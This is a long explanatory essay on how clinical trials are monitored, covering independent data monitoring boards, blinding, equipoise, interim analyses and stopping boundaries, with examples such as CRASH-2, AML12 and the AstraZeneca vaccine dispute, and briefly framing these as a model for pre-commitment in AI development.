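# Data safety monitoring boards, interim stopping rules and blinding in clinical trials, and the case for similar pre-commitment in AI development

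## Clinical trials and the reasons for looking at results early

A clinical trial tests a treatment by giving it to people and measuring what happens to them. Large trials take years, and results accumulate throughout. In many of them, an independent monitoring board (also called a data and safety monitoring board or a data monitoring committee) reads those results while the doctors treating the participants and the company or institution behind the trial do not see them. The board can recommend stopping early if the treatment looks clearly beneficial or clearly harmful, or if the trial looks very unlikely to prove anything. It usually works from statistical criteria that everyone accepted before the first results came in. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, recalls that investigators and funders typically monitored the early randomised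 trials themselves, without accepted numerical criteria and often with the data widely known. Companies that develop AI have a similar difficulty, since they also test a product while building it and have a financial stake in the results. Trial monitoring is one model for how they might commit themselves in advance.

### One trial from start to finish

The CRASH-2 trial tested whether tranexamic acid, an inexpensive drug that slows the breakdown of blood clots, saves people who are bleeding after an injury. While they were still recruiting patients, its organisers wrote in *Improving the Evidence Base for Trauma Care* (2006) that if the drug worked, it could prevent thousands of deaths from injury worldwide.

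The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine was the trial's sponsor, the institution responsible for it. The investigators were the doctors who enrolled and treated the injured at 274 hospitals in 40 countries. The participants were 20,211 people aged 16 or over who had been injured within the previous eight hours and had, or were at risk of, significant bleeding. They joined between May 2005 and January 2010, according to *Association of central capillary refill time with mortality in adult trauma patients*, a later study of the same data.

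Participants were randomly assigned to receive either the drug or a placebo, an inactive substitute. The half who received the placebo formed the control group. Because of this randomisation, the two groups differed only by luck in everything else that affects survival, including things nobody thought to measure. The treatment packs were identical apart from their numbers, so patients, doctors and trial staff could not tell drug from placebo. Without this treatment blinding, a doctor who believed in the drug might look after the treated patients slightly better or judge their condition slightly more hopefully.

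The endpoint, the outcome used to judge the drug, was death in hospital within four weeks of the injury. The organisers named it in advance because a trial collects dozens of measurements, and a few will favour any treatment by chance. Critical Care Reviews reports that 1,463 of 10,060 people (14.5%) died in the tranexamic acid group and 1,613 of 10,067 (16.0%) died in the placebo group.

### P-values, z-scores and power

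A gap of 1.5 percentage points could be a real effect or the result of chance differences between the groups. Statisticians start from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the treatment makes no difference. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one in the data.

*Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (Peto, Pike and colleagues, 1976), a guide for doctors with no statistical training, mentions a trial of ten patients, five on each treatment. All five in one group die and all five in the other survive. If the treatments are equivalent, the same five people would have died on either treatment, and randomisation happened to put them in the same group. There are 252 ways to choose five people out of ten, and two of those choices separate the dead from the living completely. The p-value is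 2/252, or about 0.008, which is below the 0.05 threshold that researchers conventionally use to call a result "statistically significant".

In a large trial it is easier to use a z-score, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone typically produces). For CRASH-2:

z = (0.1602 − 0.1454) / 0.0051 ≈ 2.9

If the null hypothesis is true, z falls more than 1.96 from zero, in either direction, 5% of the time. It falls at least as far from zero as the CRASH-2 value about 0.35% of the time, which is the trial's published p-value of 0.0035.

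The false positive rate, which statisticians also call Type I error or alpha, is the probability of declaring a benefit when there is none. People usually quote 5%, but half of that figure is errors in which a useless treatment looks harmful instead of helpful.

Power is the probability that a trial detects a benefit of a stated size if the benefit exists. The CRASH-2 planners assumed that 20% of the control group would die and that the drug might cut this by a tenth, to 18%. With 20,000 participants, such an effect gives an expected z of about 3.6. The actual z varies by chance but would exceed 1.96 about 95% of the time, so the power was 95%. Power depends mostly on the number of deaths, or of whatever event the endpoint counts. Peto and colleagues point out that a trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom die, is about as sensitive as one with 1,000 patients, 50 of whom die. A treatment that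 prevents a third of deaths is a major advance, but a trial needs about 100 deaths to have even a 50% chance of detecting it.

The chance that a significant result is wrong depends on how many of the treatments being tested are useless, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance that the treatment is useless. Peto and colleagues imagine 1,000 small trials of treatments with no effect and 200 small trials of treatments that prevent a third of deaths, with about 25 deaths in each trial. At least 50 of the first group will reach significance by luck, and only about 50 of the second group will reach it, so at least half of the significant findings are wrong. With 250 deaths per trial and the same mix of treatments, about 19 significant findings are right for every five that are wrong. This matters for early stopping because stopping early makes a trial smaller.

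### Why people look, and what goes wrong

Running a trial for five years without looking at the results would be hard to defend. Ellenberg imagines one that ends with 200 deaths in one group and five in the other. The difference would have been clear long before the end, and many of the 200 deaths could have been avoided. Early results may also show that the new treatment is the more dangerous one. Ashby and Machin (1993), in *Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees*, give the example of a British trial of high-energy neutron therapy for pelvic cancers, which was stopped early because more patients were dying on neutrons than on conventional radiotherapy. A third reason to look early is futility. When a trial is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to its planned end, continuing it uses up money and people's goodwill for very little.

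*In Global Health Research, Is It Legitimate To Stop Clinical Trials Early* also lists harm, benefit and futility as the three grounds for stopping. It adds that stopping needs its own justification, because participants accept risks so that others will learn something, and an early stop limits what anyone learns.

Early results swing widely. In the late 1990s a British leukaemia trial, AML12, compared five courses of chemotherapy with four. Its monitoring committee reviewed the results twice in 1998. At the first review, patients on five courses were dying at 0.47 times the rate of those on four (p = 0.003), and at the second, at 0.55 times the rate (p = 0.002). *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* (Wheatley and Clayton, 2003) reports that the final ratio, with 1,078 patients, was 1.09, with no sign of benefit from the fifth course. In total, 157 patients died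 with the extra course and 140 without it.

The committee had no stopping rule and let the trial continue because its members thought it implausible that one more course of treatment could do so much (Medical Xpress, 2015). A crude rule to stop whenever p fell below 0.01 would have ended the trial at the first review, and doctors would probably have given patients a gruelling extra treatment with no benefit. A bad rule can therefore lead to a worse decision than good judgement would.

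Early estimates commonly differ from final ones, and AML12 was an extreme case. Edwards, Walters and Julious (2023), in *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials*, took finished trials and recalculated the results as they would have stood after each batch of patients. In IMPROVE, a trial of surgery for burst aortic aneurysms with 613 patients, the estimate after 100 patients was more than four standard errors away from the final one. It did not settle within one standard error until 460 patients had data. In CASPER Plus, a depression trial, the error ran the other way, and a treatment that looked weak at first turned out to work.

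Chance alone would produce swings of roughly this size. If patients arrive in random order and a fraction f of the data is in, the typical gap between the running estimate and the final one is √(1/f − 1) times the final standard error. This multiplier is 3 with a tenth of the data, 1 at the halfway point and a third with nine tenths. The gap in IMPROVE at 100 patients was larger than typical, but not extremely improbable.

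Early results are sometimes right. *Avoiding Under- and Overrecruitment in Behavioral Intervention Trials Using Bayesian Sequential Designs* re-examines a trial of a programme to help people drink less. The p-value crossed the 0.05 line several times before settling below it at about 200 responses, and by 250, about 12% of the planned number, the estimates were close to the final ones. But nobody watching at the time could have known that the trial would not turn out like AML12. Each extra look also adds another chance of getting a "significant" result by luck, so the false positive rate rises unless the statisticians correct for it.

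Seeing early results can also change how people behave. A doctor who hears that the new drug is ahead may stop enrolling patients, or enrol only those she would be comfortable having on the old one. A company may want to change the trial while it is still running. Either reaction can ruin the comparison, even if the early lead was due to chance.

### Present participants and future patients

When a trial's evidence so far slightly favours one treatment, the next person to enrol has better odds with that treatment, but future patients are better off if the trial continues until its answer is reliable. Ashby and Machin describe this as a conflict of interest between the two groups, and it still arises. *Clinical equipoise and ethical challenges in expanding endovascular stroke thrombectomy practice*, on trials of mechanical clot removal in stroke, asks whether researchers could justify letting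 more control patients die or become disabled to get firmer evidence.

The usual ethical condition for randomising people is equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. The legal scholar Charles Fried introduced a version in which the individual doctor must be uncertain. CRASH-2 had a similar entry criterion, which excluded patients if the responsible doctor saw a clear reason to give or withhold the drug.

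Taken strictly, this kind of equipoise cannot last through a trial. Peto and colleagues point out that a trial that ends with good evidence would have had almost as good evidence one patient earlier, so a doctor who had followed the trend would struggle to justify leaving the last patient's treatment to chance. The same applies to the patient before, and so on back. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, extends this argument to the start of the trial. The first pair of patients adds as much to the final statistics as the last pair, so a doctor who worries about the last pair should start worrying straight after the first.

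Freedman's solution was to look for uncertainty in the profession rather than in the individual doctor. He called the older idea theoretical equipoise, which requires exactly balanced evidence and can be upset by a hunch. His replacement, clinical equipoise, exists as long as expert clinicians disagree about which treatment to prefer, or would disagree if they all knew the evidence. A doctor with a firm preference can still enrol patients, provided she accepts that competent colleagues prefer the alternative. Equipoise in this sense ends when no open-minded clinician who had seen the results would still choose the inferior treatment.

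This is much easier to defend, and many ethics committees now use it, but it has critics. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody deny that researchers owe participants everything that doctors owe patients, and so see no reason to require equipoise. It is also harder to apply to newer trial designs. In the I-SPY2 trial, which *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* discusses, a drug could move on to a larger confirmatory trial once its estimated probability of success there passed 85%. By that point, people may no longer be very uncertain about the drug.

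While a trial is running, only people who have seen the interim results can judge whether clinical equipoise still holds. The physician Thomas Chalmers had proposed that a small committee make this judgment and that the treating doctors not see the results. Freedman objected that doctors have a duty to find out whatever bears on their patients' care, and that agreeing not to know is like failing to phone the laboratory for a test result. His own theory seems to answer most of this objection. Interim results too weak to persuade the profession give a doctor no professional reason to prefer either treatment, and once the results are strong enough, the committee can recommend stopping the trial. A patient might still want to act on weak evidence, but investigators can at least tell her before she joins that neither she nor her doctor will see it.

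### Pre-commitment and the three safeguards

Pre-commitment means fixing, before anyone knows the results, what one will do for each possible result, in a way that is hard to undo. People easily confuse it with plans, forecasts and guidelines, which are less binding. The CRASH-2 organisers planned to enrol 20,000 people, but a plan is an intention that its makers can revise when circumstances change. They also forecast that 20% of the control group would die. The true figure was 16%, which lowered the trial's power to detect a one-tenth reduction in deaths to about 88%, but a wrong forecast does not break a commitment. A guideline is closer to pre-commitment because it sets out what a given result would normally lead to, but it leaves the decision to the reader.

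Stopping criteria in trials fall somewhere between a guideline and a full pre-commitment. Ellenberg says that boards treat them as guidelines rather than strict rules because something unforeseen can happen. For example, a drug may meet the criterion for benefit just as an unexpected safety problem appears. But she does not think that members may ignore the criteria merely because they doubt that the effect is as large as it looks. Members with that worry should have asked for stricter criteria at the start. The criteria are also written down, so a board that departs from them has to explain why.

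Modern trials combine three safeguards: a rule fixed beforehand, reviewers with no stake in the result, and interim results kept from the people who run the trial. Each covers a weakness in the others. Reviewers have to apply the rule and decide what to do when it doesn't fit the case, and those with money or reputation at risk will be tempted to interpret it in their own favor. Without a rule, even impartial reviewers can convince themselves that a striking early result is real. And if the sponsor can see the interim results, it can pressure the reviewers or alter the trial before any rule applies.

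Researchers did not adopt monitoring boards, stopping rules and blinding together. In 1976 Peto and colleagues wrote that the British committee overseeing the Medical Research Council's leukaemia trials had not taken up Chalmers's proposal, partly because so few of its trials had found any difference, but that it might have to some day. By 1998 an independent committee was reviewing the results of AML12, one of the Council's leukaemia trials, but there was still no stopping rule.

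## The monitoring board: members, powers and independence

American researchers took up monitoring boards earlier than their British colleagues. In the 1960s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, was funding large trials that ran across many hospitals. In 1967 a group of outside advisers, chaired by the biostatistician Bernard Greenberg, told NIH's heart institute how to organise them. Their report, now known as the Greenberg Report, proposed a formal committee to review the results as they came in. According to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the advisers thought that somebody had to watch the results to keep participants safe, but they did not expect the people who had designed or were running a trial to be fully objective about them.

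The Coronary Drug Project was one of the first trials to have such a committee. It began in 1966 and tested five cholesterol-lowering drug regimens against a placebo in 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack. The organisers dropped three regimens (two doses of oestrogen and a thyroid hormone) early because these seemed to be doing more harm than good. Neither of the other two drugs had clearly reduced deaths by the planned end of the trial.

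For the next two decades, boards mainly oversaw government trials. Drug companies began to use them more in the 1990s, especially in trials where participants were at risk of death or serious illness.

### From appointment to recommendation

The sponsor usually chooses the board's members, sometimes together with the committee that runs the trial. Most are doctors who know the disease or specialists in clinical trials. The FDA also recommends a biostatistician and, if the risks are unusually high, an ethicist. *Data and Safety Monitoring Boards in NIH Clinical Trials* (2013), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined 44 NIH trials that finished in 2009 and 2010. Their boards had seven members on average, and the smallest had four.

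Before appointing anyone, the sponsor checks for conflicts of interest. A candidate who owns shares in the sponsor could gain from interpreting the results too favorably, and one with ties to a competitor could gain from interpreting them too harshly. FDA advises that members have no continuing financial relationship with either company, apart from their pay for serving on the board. It also treats strong opinions as a possible conflict, since a cardiologist who has argued for years that a drug works may find it hard to judge unfavorable results objectively. Because members' circumstances can change during a long trial, the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025) advises them to report any new connections at every meeting.

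The board and the sponsor then agree on a charter, which either side can draft. The charter sets out which questions the board will answer, what it may recommend, how often it will meet, how many members make a quorum and who may see which data. It also contains or summarises the statistical criteria for stopping, and CTTI recommends stating whether those criteria are binding. FDA wants every member to have accepted the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before enrolment begins. If the board changed its procedures after seeing the results, the results might have influenced the changes. For the same reason, FDA and CTTI advise against letting a board redesign a trial once it has seen how the treatment groups compare.

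Charters have become longer and more detailed since 2006. CTTI prefers them short and free of legal language, so that the board can respond to unforeseen events. A short charter is easier to use, but it can leave people arguing about procedure when a decision is urgent.

A typical meeting begins with an open session, which the sponsor and investigators can attend. It covers recruitment, dropouts, late data and other matters that don't reveal which treatment is ahead. The sponsor may also bring news from outside the trial, such as results for a similar drug. Everyone then leaves except the board and the statistician who prepared the figures. In the closed session that follows, the members compare deaths, side effects and benefits between the groups. Some boards see the groups labelled only as A and B, but the FDA still treats such data as unblinded. Someone who knows the drug's usual side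 effects could often work out which group is which.

FDA recommends giving the board data on benefit even if its main job is safety. A rise in serious infections might justify stopping a trial if the drug has no benefit, but might be acceptable if the drug prevents many deaths. If the standard tables leave a question open, the board can ask for further analyses or call an extra meeting. CTTI advises letting the board do so without informing the sponsor, who might otherwise guess that something was wrong.

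A typical closed session involves two statisticians. One is a voting member of the board. The other, the independent statistician, prepares and presents the interim results but has no vote. In many older trials, the statistician who had helped design the study also prepared and presented these results. Ellenberg describes how that can cause trouble. If a heart failure trial is measuring symptoms when another study reports that a similar drug saves lives, the sponsor may want to make survival the main endpoint. If its statistician already knows that survival looks good in the current trial, critics can ask whether he would have discouraged the change if survival had looked bad.

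Most industry trials therefore use a separate statistician for the interim results, but this person may know less about the trial and so may miss things or explain them badly. Ellenberg mentions an alternative in which the original statistician keeps reporting to the board and a colleague who has not seen the results takes over any decision about changing the design. The board still hears from someone who knows the trial well, but the arrangement works only if the original statistician stays out of the decision.

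At the end of the closed session, the board agrees whether to advise the sponsor to continue the trial, continue with changes, pause enrolment or stop. A single sentence is enough if the board recommends no changes. When it does recommend a change, FDA advises it to explain its reasons but release only the data the sponsor needs to decide, since the trial may continue. The board keeps separate minutes of the closed session, which FDA can request after the trial ends.

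In the NIH trials with meeting records, boards reviewed the data for four and a half years on average, usually once or twice a year. Most of their recommendations were to continue the trial without changes, and about a fifth were to continue with changes, for example to the consent form or the treatment.

### Other committees

Several other groups oversee a large trial, and their names are easy to confuse. The main practical difference is whether they see results by treatment group while the trial is running.

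| Group | What it does | Sees interim results by treatment group? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring board | Weighs benefit against harm and advises the sponsor | Yes |
| Ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board) | Approves the trial and checks that its risks remain acceptable | Generally no |
| Steering committee | Oversees recruitment, dropouts and other practical matters; usually includes the sponsor's staff | No |
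| Endpoint committee | Decides whether a reported event, such as a suspected heart attack, meets the trial's definition | No |
| Adaptation committee | Recommends design changes that the trial plan allows for, such as dropping one dose | Yes |

A trial cannot start at a hospital without an ethics committee's approval, while a monitoring board has no power to approve or forbid anything. But the board knows which group is doing better in a running trial, and the ethics committee generally has to judge the trial without that information. The FDA expects the sponsor or the investigators to tell the committee about significant new information, including the board's recommendations.

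A board should not do the endpoint committee's job, because knowing which treatment is ahead could affect how its members judge doubtful cases. The board can do an adaptation committee's work, although FDA suggests this mainly for simple designs. In a complicated design, the extra statistical work could distract members from protecting participants.

### Advisory power

A board can only recommend stopping a trial, and the sponsor makes the decision even when the results have crossed a stopping boundary that everyone agreed on in advance.

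Sponsors nevertheless have reasons to listen to their boards. If a board reports that a drug may be causing serious harm, US rules require the sponsor to investigate whether it must notify FDA. FDA also asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation, including those about less serious side effects. Under CTTI's procedure for disagreements, the sponsor and board first try to settle the matter. If they fail, the sponsor makes the final decision but sends it to regulators and ethics committees, along with its reasons and the board's written recommendation. Those bodies can then act on their own judgment.

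The NIH trials give some idea of how often sponsors comply with a board's recommendation to stop. The HHS Office of Inspector General had records of 399 closed meetings from 39 trials. The boards recommended stopping seven trials, and all seven ended, but the sponsor had little reason to resist because four of the treatments weren't working and the other three trials couldn't recruit enough people. No sponsor had to give up a promising product because of a safety concern, which would be a much harder test of compliance.

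Many trials have no board. FDA regulations require one only for emergency research that enrolls some participants without their consent, for instance because they are unconscious. An ethics committee can approve such research only if the trial has an independent board, among other protections. FDA strongly recommends a board for other trials where participants risk death or serious illness. It also accepts that a board may be of little use in a short trial, which could end before the members had anything to discuss.

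NIH has been stricter than FDA about the trials it pays for. In 1998 the inspector general recommended that both agencies define which trials needed boards. FDA responded with non-binding advice, while NIH required boards for Phase III trials (large trials meant to confirm that a treatment works) that involve several sites and potential risk. Some NIH institutes go further. For example, NINR (2026), the nursing research institute, requires a board for multi-site clinical trials in general.

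NIH may soon relax this requirement. On 2 November 2026 it published a draft policy that would drop the general requirement for boards in Phase III or multi-site trials, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers. Each study would instead need a monitoring plan suited to its risks. The policy would also cover clinical research other than trials, which makes up almost two-thirds of NIH's clinical portfolio, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*. More studies would therefore have some monitoring, but fewer might have a board. The public can comment until 6 January 2027.

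### FDA's 2024 draft

FDA's current guidance is *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). The 2024 draft would replace it but keep the basic arrangement, in which an independent board advises and the sponsor decides. Since 2006, the use of boards has spread to smaller trials, early trials in serious diseases, and trials that adjust their design along the way. Some boards now follow a drug through a whole series of trials.

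The draft discusses when a board should also decide on planned adaptations and when a separate committee would be better. It covers boards that oversee several related trials, which may need to share confidential results if a safety problem appears in one of them. It also distinguishes a board from a team that only reviews side effects for safety reports to FDA. Such a team may need to know who received which treatment, but FDA does not want it to see whether the treatment is working.

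*Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) summarises several objections to the draft guidance from companies and patient groups. AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, complained that FDA had not explained why a group reviewing safety should not see the data on benefit. Regeneron, a drug company, asked FDA to clarify that this restriction did not apply to boards. The request seems reasonable, since FDA recommends elsewhere in the draft that boards see both kinds of data. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation asked FDA to restore the 2006 guidance's mention of patient representatives.

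The draft was still not final in late 2026. In July, Advarra, which sells board services, described it as neither final nor in effect (*The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, 2026), and FDA's page for the document has the same wording. The previous version was also slow to appear. FDA held a public meeting about it in November 2001 (FDA, 2001), and the final text came out in March 2006. Even a final version would only be advice, because "should" in FDA guidance means that something is recommended, and sponsors may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

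### How independent is the board?

The sponsor of a commercial trial selects and pays the board members who will judge its product, and may hire them again. Members might therefore hesitate to recommend something that would cost the sponsor a lot of money. This is hard to study because outsiders rarely know what a different board would have recommended from the same data.

Ellenberg discusses the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), which its manufacturer withdrew because it harmed the heart and blood vessels. Investigators later discovered that the chair of the monitoring board for one important trial had substantial financial ties to the manufacturer. Many people suspected that he had not examined the safety data critically enough. As Ellenberg says, nobody can prove whether such ties influenced a particular person. But the suspicion alone does damage, because a board is supposed to make a trial's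 results more believable.

Some critics want an independent public body to choose the members. Ellenberg doubts that one organisation could find suitable experts for every industry trial. She suggests that FDA could review the names a company proposes, as it already does for its own advisory committees, and reject anyone with an apparent conflict. A central ethics committee could do the same. Either option would need more staff and money, but the sponsor would no longer make the final decision on who monitors its trial.

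Strict independence rules can also make it hard to find qualified members. The people who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies that develop treatments for it. In a rare disease there may be only a handful of experts, and excluding everyone with a past connection or a firm opinion could leave an independent board that lacks the expertise to interpret the data. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, made a similar point to FDA, arguing that the number of boards was growing while few people were qualified to serve on them. PhRMA's members would benefit from looser rules, but the shortage seems to be real. The inspector general also found that NIH had trouble recruiting and training board members.

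CTTI recommends disclosing minor connections and excluding people with serious ones. It would accept someone who had served on a board for one of the sponsor's other products several years earlier, as long as the sponsor and the other members knew. FDA lets the sponsor's experts share their knowledge with the board in open sessions. This is probably the best use of them, since they can explain the trial without seeing the results or voting.

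Government sponsors can also put pressure on boards. Ellenberg gives the example of the Women's Health Initiative, a group of large trials that included hormone therapy after menopause. Staff from its sponsor, NIH's heart institute, saw the interim results and took part in the board's discussions. They refused to let the members meet without them and at times pressed for particular recommendations. Many academic experts depend on NIH for grants, so they may have been as reluctant to upset its staff as a paid consultant would be to upset a company. The institute later changed its policy to allow private sessions. NIH's infectious disease institute went further and excluded staff with any scientific involvement in a study from its interim monitoring.

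This history makes it less impressive that all seven recommendations were accepted. NIH staff attended some closed meetings, and the inspector general warned that their presence made boards look less independent. A sponsor that can influence recommendations before the board makes them will seldom need to reject them afterwards.

Members also worry about being sued. Companies often promise to cover their legal costs, but Ellenberg points out that the lawyers defending the member would then owe their main duty to the company. She would prefer members to buy their own insurance and include the cost in their fees. However, insurers have little information for setting a price because the known cases ended in confidential settlements.

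### The AstraZeneca dispute

In March 2021 a monitoring board forced AstraZeneca to revise the figures from its Covid-19 vaccine trial within days, although the board had no formal power over the company's public statements. The trial had more than 32,000 participants, mostly in the United States, and the US government helped to pay for it. NIH had appointed the board, which also oversaw other companies' Covid-19 vaccine trials.

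On 22 March AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine was 79% effective at preventing symptomatic disease. The figure came from a planned interim analysis of 141 cases, with data up to 17 February. The board had seen the cases that accumulated after that date. It wrote to the company and the government agencies involved, saying that the announcement relied on outdated and potentially misleading data. According to the letter, which American newspapers obtained, the vaccine's efficacy was between 69% and 74% in newer data.

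Shortly after midnight, NIH's infectious disease institute made the board's concern public. It urged AstraZeneca to work with the board and release accurate, up-to-date figures as quickly as possible. The company replied that it had used the cut-off date in its plan and that newer results were consistent with its first announcement. On 25 March it published an analysis of 190 cases that put efficacy at 76%, and the later journal article reported 74%.

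These differences are small, and all the figures show an effective vaccine. AstraZeneca had reported an analysis it planned in advance, but such an analysis can still mislead if the company already has newer, less favourable data and does not mention them. The board could object with authority because it knew the newer results and had no product to sell.

Unusually, the board's letter went to a government agency as well as to AstraZeneca, and the agency was willing to tell the public about the objection within hours. An ordinary industry board reports to the company that appointed it, and its members normally promise to keep what they learn confidential. This board's expertise would have counted for much less if only AstraZeneca had received the letter.

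### When the funder ends the trial

A board advises on what the results mean for the trial. It has no say over whether funding continues, and a funder can withdraw support for reasons unrelated to the results.

This happened on a large scale in 2025, when NIH terminated research grants under the Trump administration. Vishal Patel and colleagues reported in a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that 383 of 11,008 NIH-funded trials, about 3.5%, lost grants between the end of February and the middle of August. More than 74,000 people were enrolled in those trials. Some of the trials had already finished and others may have found money elsewhere, so fewer than 383 stopped early. The count is still far higher than the seven trials that boards recommended stopping in the inspector general's sample, but that sample was much smaller and covered only one kind of trial.

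When a board recommends stopping, it has looked at the results and considered what will happen to the participants. It may conclude that they should switch to the better treatment, or that doctors should follow them for longer to check for side effects. An agency can cancel a grant because its priorities have changed, without looking at the results. The trial may then be too small to answer its question, even if its participants took risks.

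A charter offers little protection here, because it covers how a trial is monitored and does not oblige anyone to keep funding it. NIH has since made its position more explicit with a term in awards issued from October 2025. According to Harvard Medical School, the term allows NIH, as far as the law permits, to end funding if a project no longer serves the agency's goals or priorities. A funder can therefore stop a trial for other reasons even if the researcher has accepted detailed rules about when the results would justify stopping.

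## Repeated looks at the data and the boundaries for stopping early for benefit

A board that wants to stop a trial early for benefit has to decide whether the results so far are strong enough. The usual z-score threshold of 1.96 is too low for this, because it assumes a single test at the end of the trial.

### Why repeated testing fails

By the 1960s statisticians knew that testing at the 5% level indefinitely would eventually produce a significant result for a useless treatment, but they did not know how quickly the false positive rate rose in a trial of ordinary length. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the rate for three kinds of data. For normally distributed results, it is about 8% with two equally spaced looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten.

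Few doctors could follow the mathematics. In 1974 Klim McPherson, one of the three, put the main results into two small tables in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The first showed how the error grows, and the second gave the stricter p-value needed to bring it back to 5%, which is 0.0107 for ten looks. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, argue that his use of ordinary p-values made the problem clear to people without statistical training. Most trials still took decades to correct for it. In the 1970s researchers worked with paper forms and hand calculators, and they seldom had usable interim data.

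Ten looks at the data, each tested at the 5% level, produce a false positive about 20% of the time. Independent looks would produce one 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but each look includes all the data from earlier looks. Let Z(t) be the z-score when a fraction t of the planned information has been collected. Multiplying it by √t gives a running total, B(t) = √t × Z(t). Each new batch of patients adds an amount to B that does not depend on earlier batches. If the treatment does nothing, that amount averages zero and its variance equals the batch's share of the planned information. The z-scores at two fractions s and t, with s the earlier, therefore have a correlation of √(s/t).

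The test statistic halfway through a trial has a correlation of 0.71 with the final one, and at 80% of the data the correlation is 0.89. A look that comes soon after another adds little risk of a false positive because it tests mostly the same data. The second look therefore raises the false positive rate by three percentage points, while the sixth to tenth looks together raise it by only five.

The same formula shows that a lead due to chance tends to shrink as the trial continues. If a useless treatment has a z-score of 2.2 at the halfway point, its expected final score is 0.71 × 2.2, or about 1.6, and it has only a 28% chance of finishing above 1.96. A board that stops the trial at 1.96 leaves no time for the lead to shrink.

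### Three boundaries

A boundary corrects for this by requiring a z-score higher than 1.96 at some or all of the looks. In 1977 the British statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same higher threshold every time. Course notes from the University of Washington (2023) define it as the value c for which the chance of reaching c at any of the looks equals the false positive rate the planners will accept. The value of c is 2.18 with two looks, 2.41 with five and 2.56 with ten. With two looks, it would be 2.24 if the results at each look were independent, but they are correlated, which allows a slightly lower threshold.

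In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed keeping the threshold constant for the running total B instead of the z-score. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) gives the resulting z-score threshold at look j of K as a constant times √(K/j). For five looks the constant is 2.04, so the threshold falls from 2.04 × √5, or 4.56, at the first look to 2.04 at the last. A treatment needs the same total lead to stop the trial at any look, and only an extraordinarily effective one could build that lead with a fifth of the data.

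The third boundary comes from John Haybittle, who suggested it in 1971, and from the 1976 guide by Peto and colleagues. Stopping early requires a p-value below 0.001 at an interim look, and the final analysis uses the ordinary threshold of 0.05. This controls the false positive rate only approximately, but four interim looks can add at most 0.4 percentage points, so with five looks the overall rate cannot exceed 5.4%.

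The table compares the three for five equally spaced looks, with two-sided p-values in brackets. The last two rows describe a trial that would need 1,000 participants for 90% power if nobody looked early.

| | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look 1 (20% of data) | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| Look 2 (40%) | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.001) | 3.29 (0.001) |
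| Look 3 (60%) | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.008) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| Look 4 (80%) | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| Final analysis | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) | 1.96 (0.05) |
| Largest possible trial | about 1,210 | about 1,030 | 1,000 |
| Average size if the treatment works as well as planned | about 690 | about 750 | about 840 |

The choice of boundary would have mattered in the AML12 leukaemia trial, where a striking early lead later vanished. Pocock's boundary for five looks would have called for stopping at the first review, while Haybittle-Peto would have let the trial continue at both reviews.

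If the treatment works, Pocock's boundary gives the shortest trial on average. But the sponsor has to plan and pay for a trial that might be a fifth larger, and may well need all those participants if the effect is smaller than expected. A trial that runs to its planned end and finishes with p = 0.03 also fails to meet the boundary's final threshold, although the same data would count as a success if nobody had looked early. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, notes that many clinicians find this hard to accept.

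Another reason for high early thresholds is that the earliest data are often the worst, since staff may still be making mistakes with the protocol in the first months of a trial. Trials stopped very early also tend to exaggerate the benefit. Pocock later advised against using his own procedure, according to the University of Washington.

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary avoids most of these problems. It adds only about 3% to the trial's maximum sample size, and its final threshold is close to 1.96. But it makes a very early stop almost impossible, even for a treatment that is saving many lives. If the treatment has the effect the planners expected, the chance of stopping at the first of five looks is about one in a thousand.

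Haybittle-Peto needs no extra participants. Its final threshold is the ordinary one, so the interim looks can only add to the chance of success. It is also easy to explain to a board. Its weakness is the sudden drop in the threshold at the final look, which the University of Washington notes call the "reversal of fortune" problem. A trial with a z-score of 3.2 at the fourth look would continue, and if the score then fell to 2.0 at the final look, the trial would count as a success even though the evidence had weakened.

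Adding looks increases the required sample size under all three boundaries, but each extra look adds less than the one before. *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (2025) examines designs with up to nine stages. The extra sample size rises steeply between two and four stages and more slowly after that, and it is much smaller for O'Brien-Fleming than for Pocock. The paper also searches for the best timing. With O'Brien-Fleming, the best schedule uses fewer participants when the treatment works, but it has a larger maximum sample size and uses more participants when the treatment doesn't work.

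Statisticians argued about the best boundary through the 1980s and 1990s. Gluud and Thorlund write that by about 2000 most had come to favour conservative ones such as O'Brien-Fleming and Haybittle-Peto. This seems right for most trials, because the benefit of stopping at the first look instead of the second is usually small compared with the harm of a false positive.

### Spending the error rate

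The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming calculations assume a fixed number of looks at equal intervals. But boards meet on calendar dates, and deaths or infections can occur faster or slower than expected, so a meeting planned for the halfway point might take place with 40% of the expected events.

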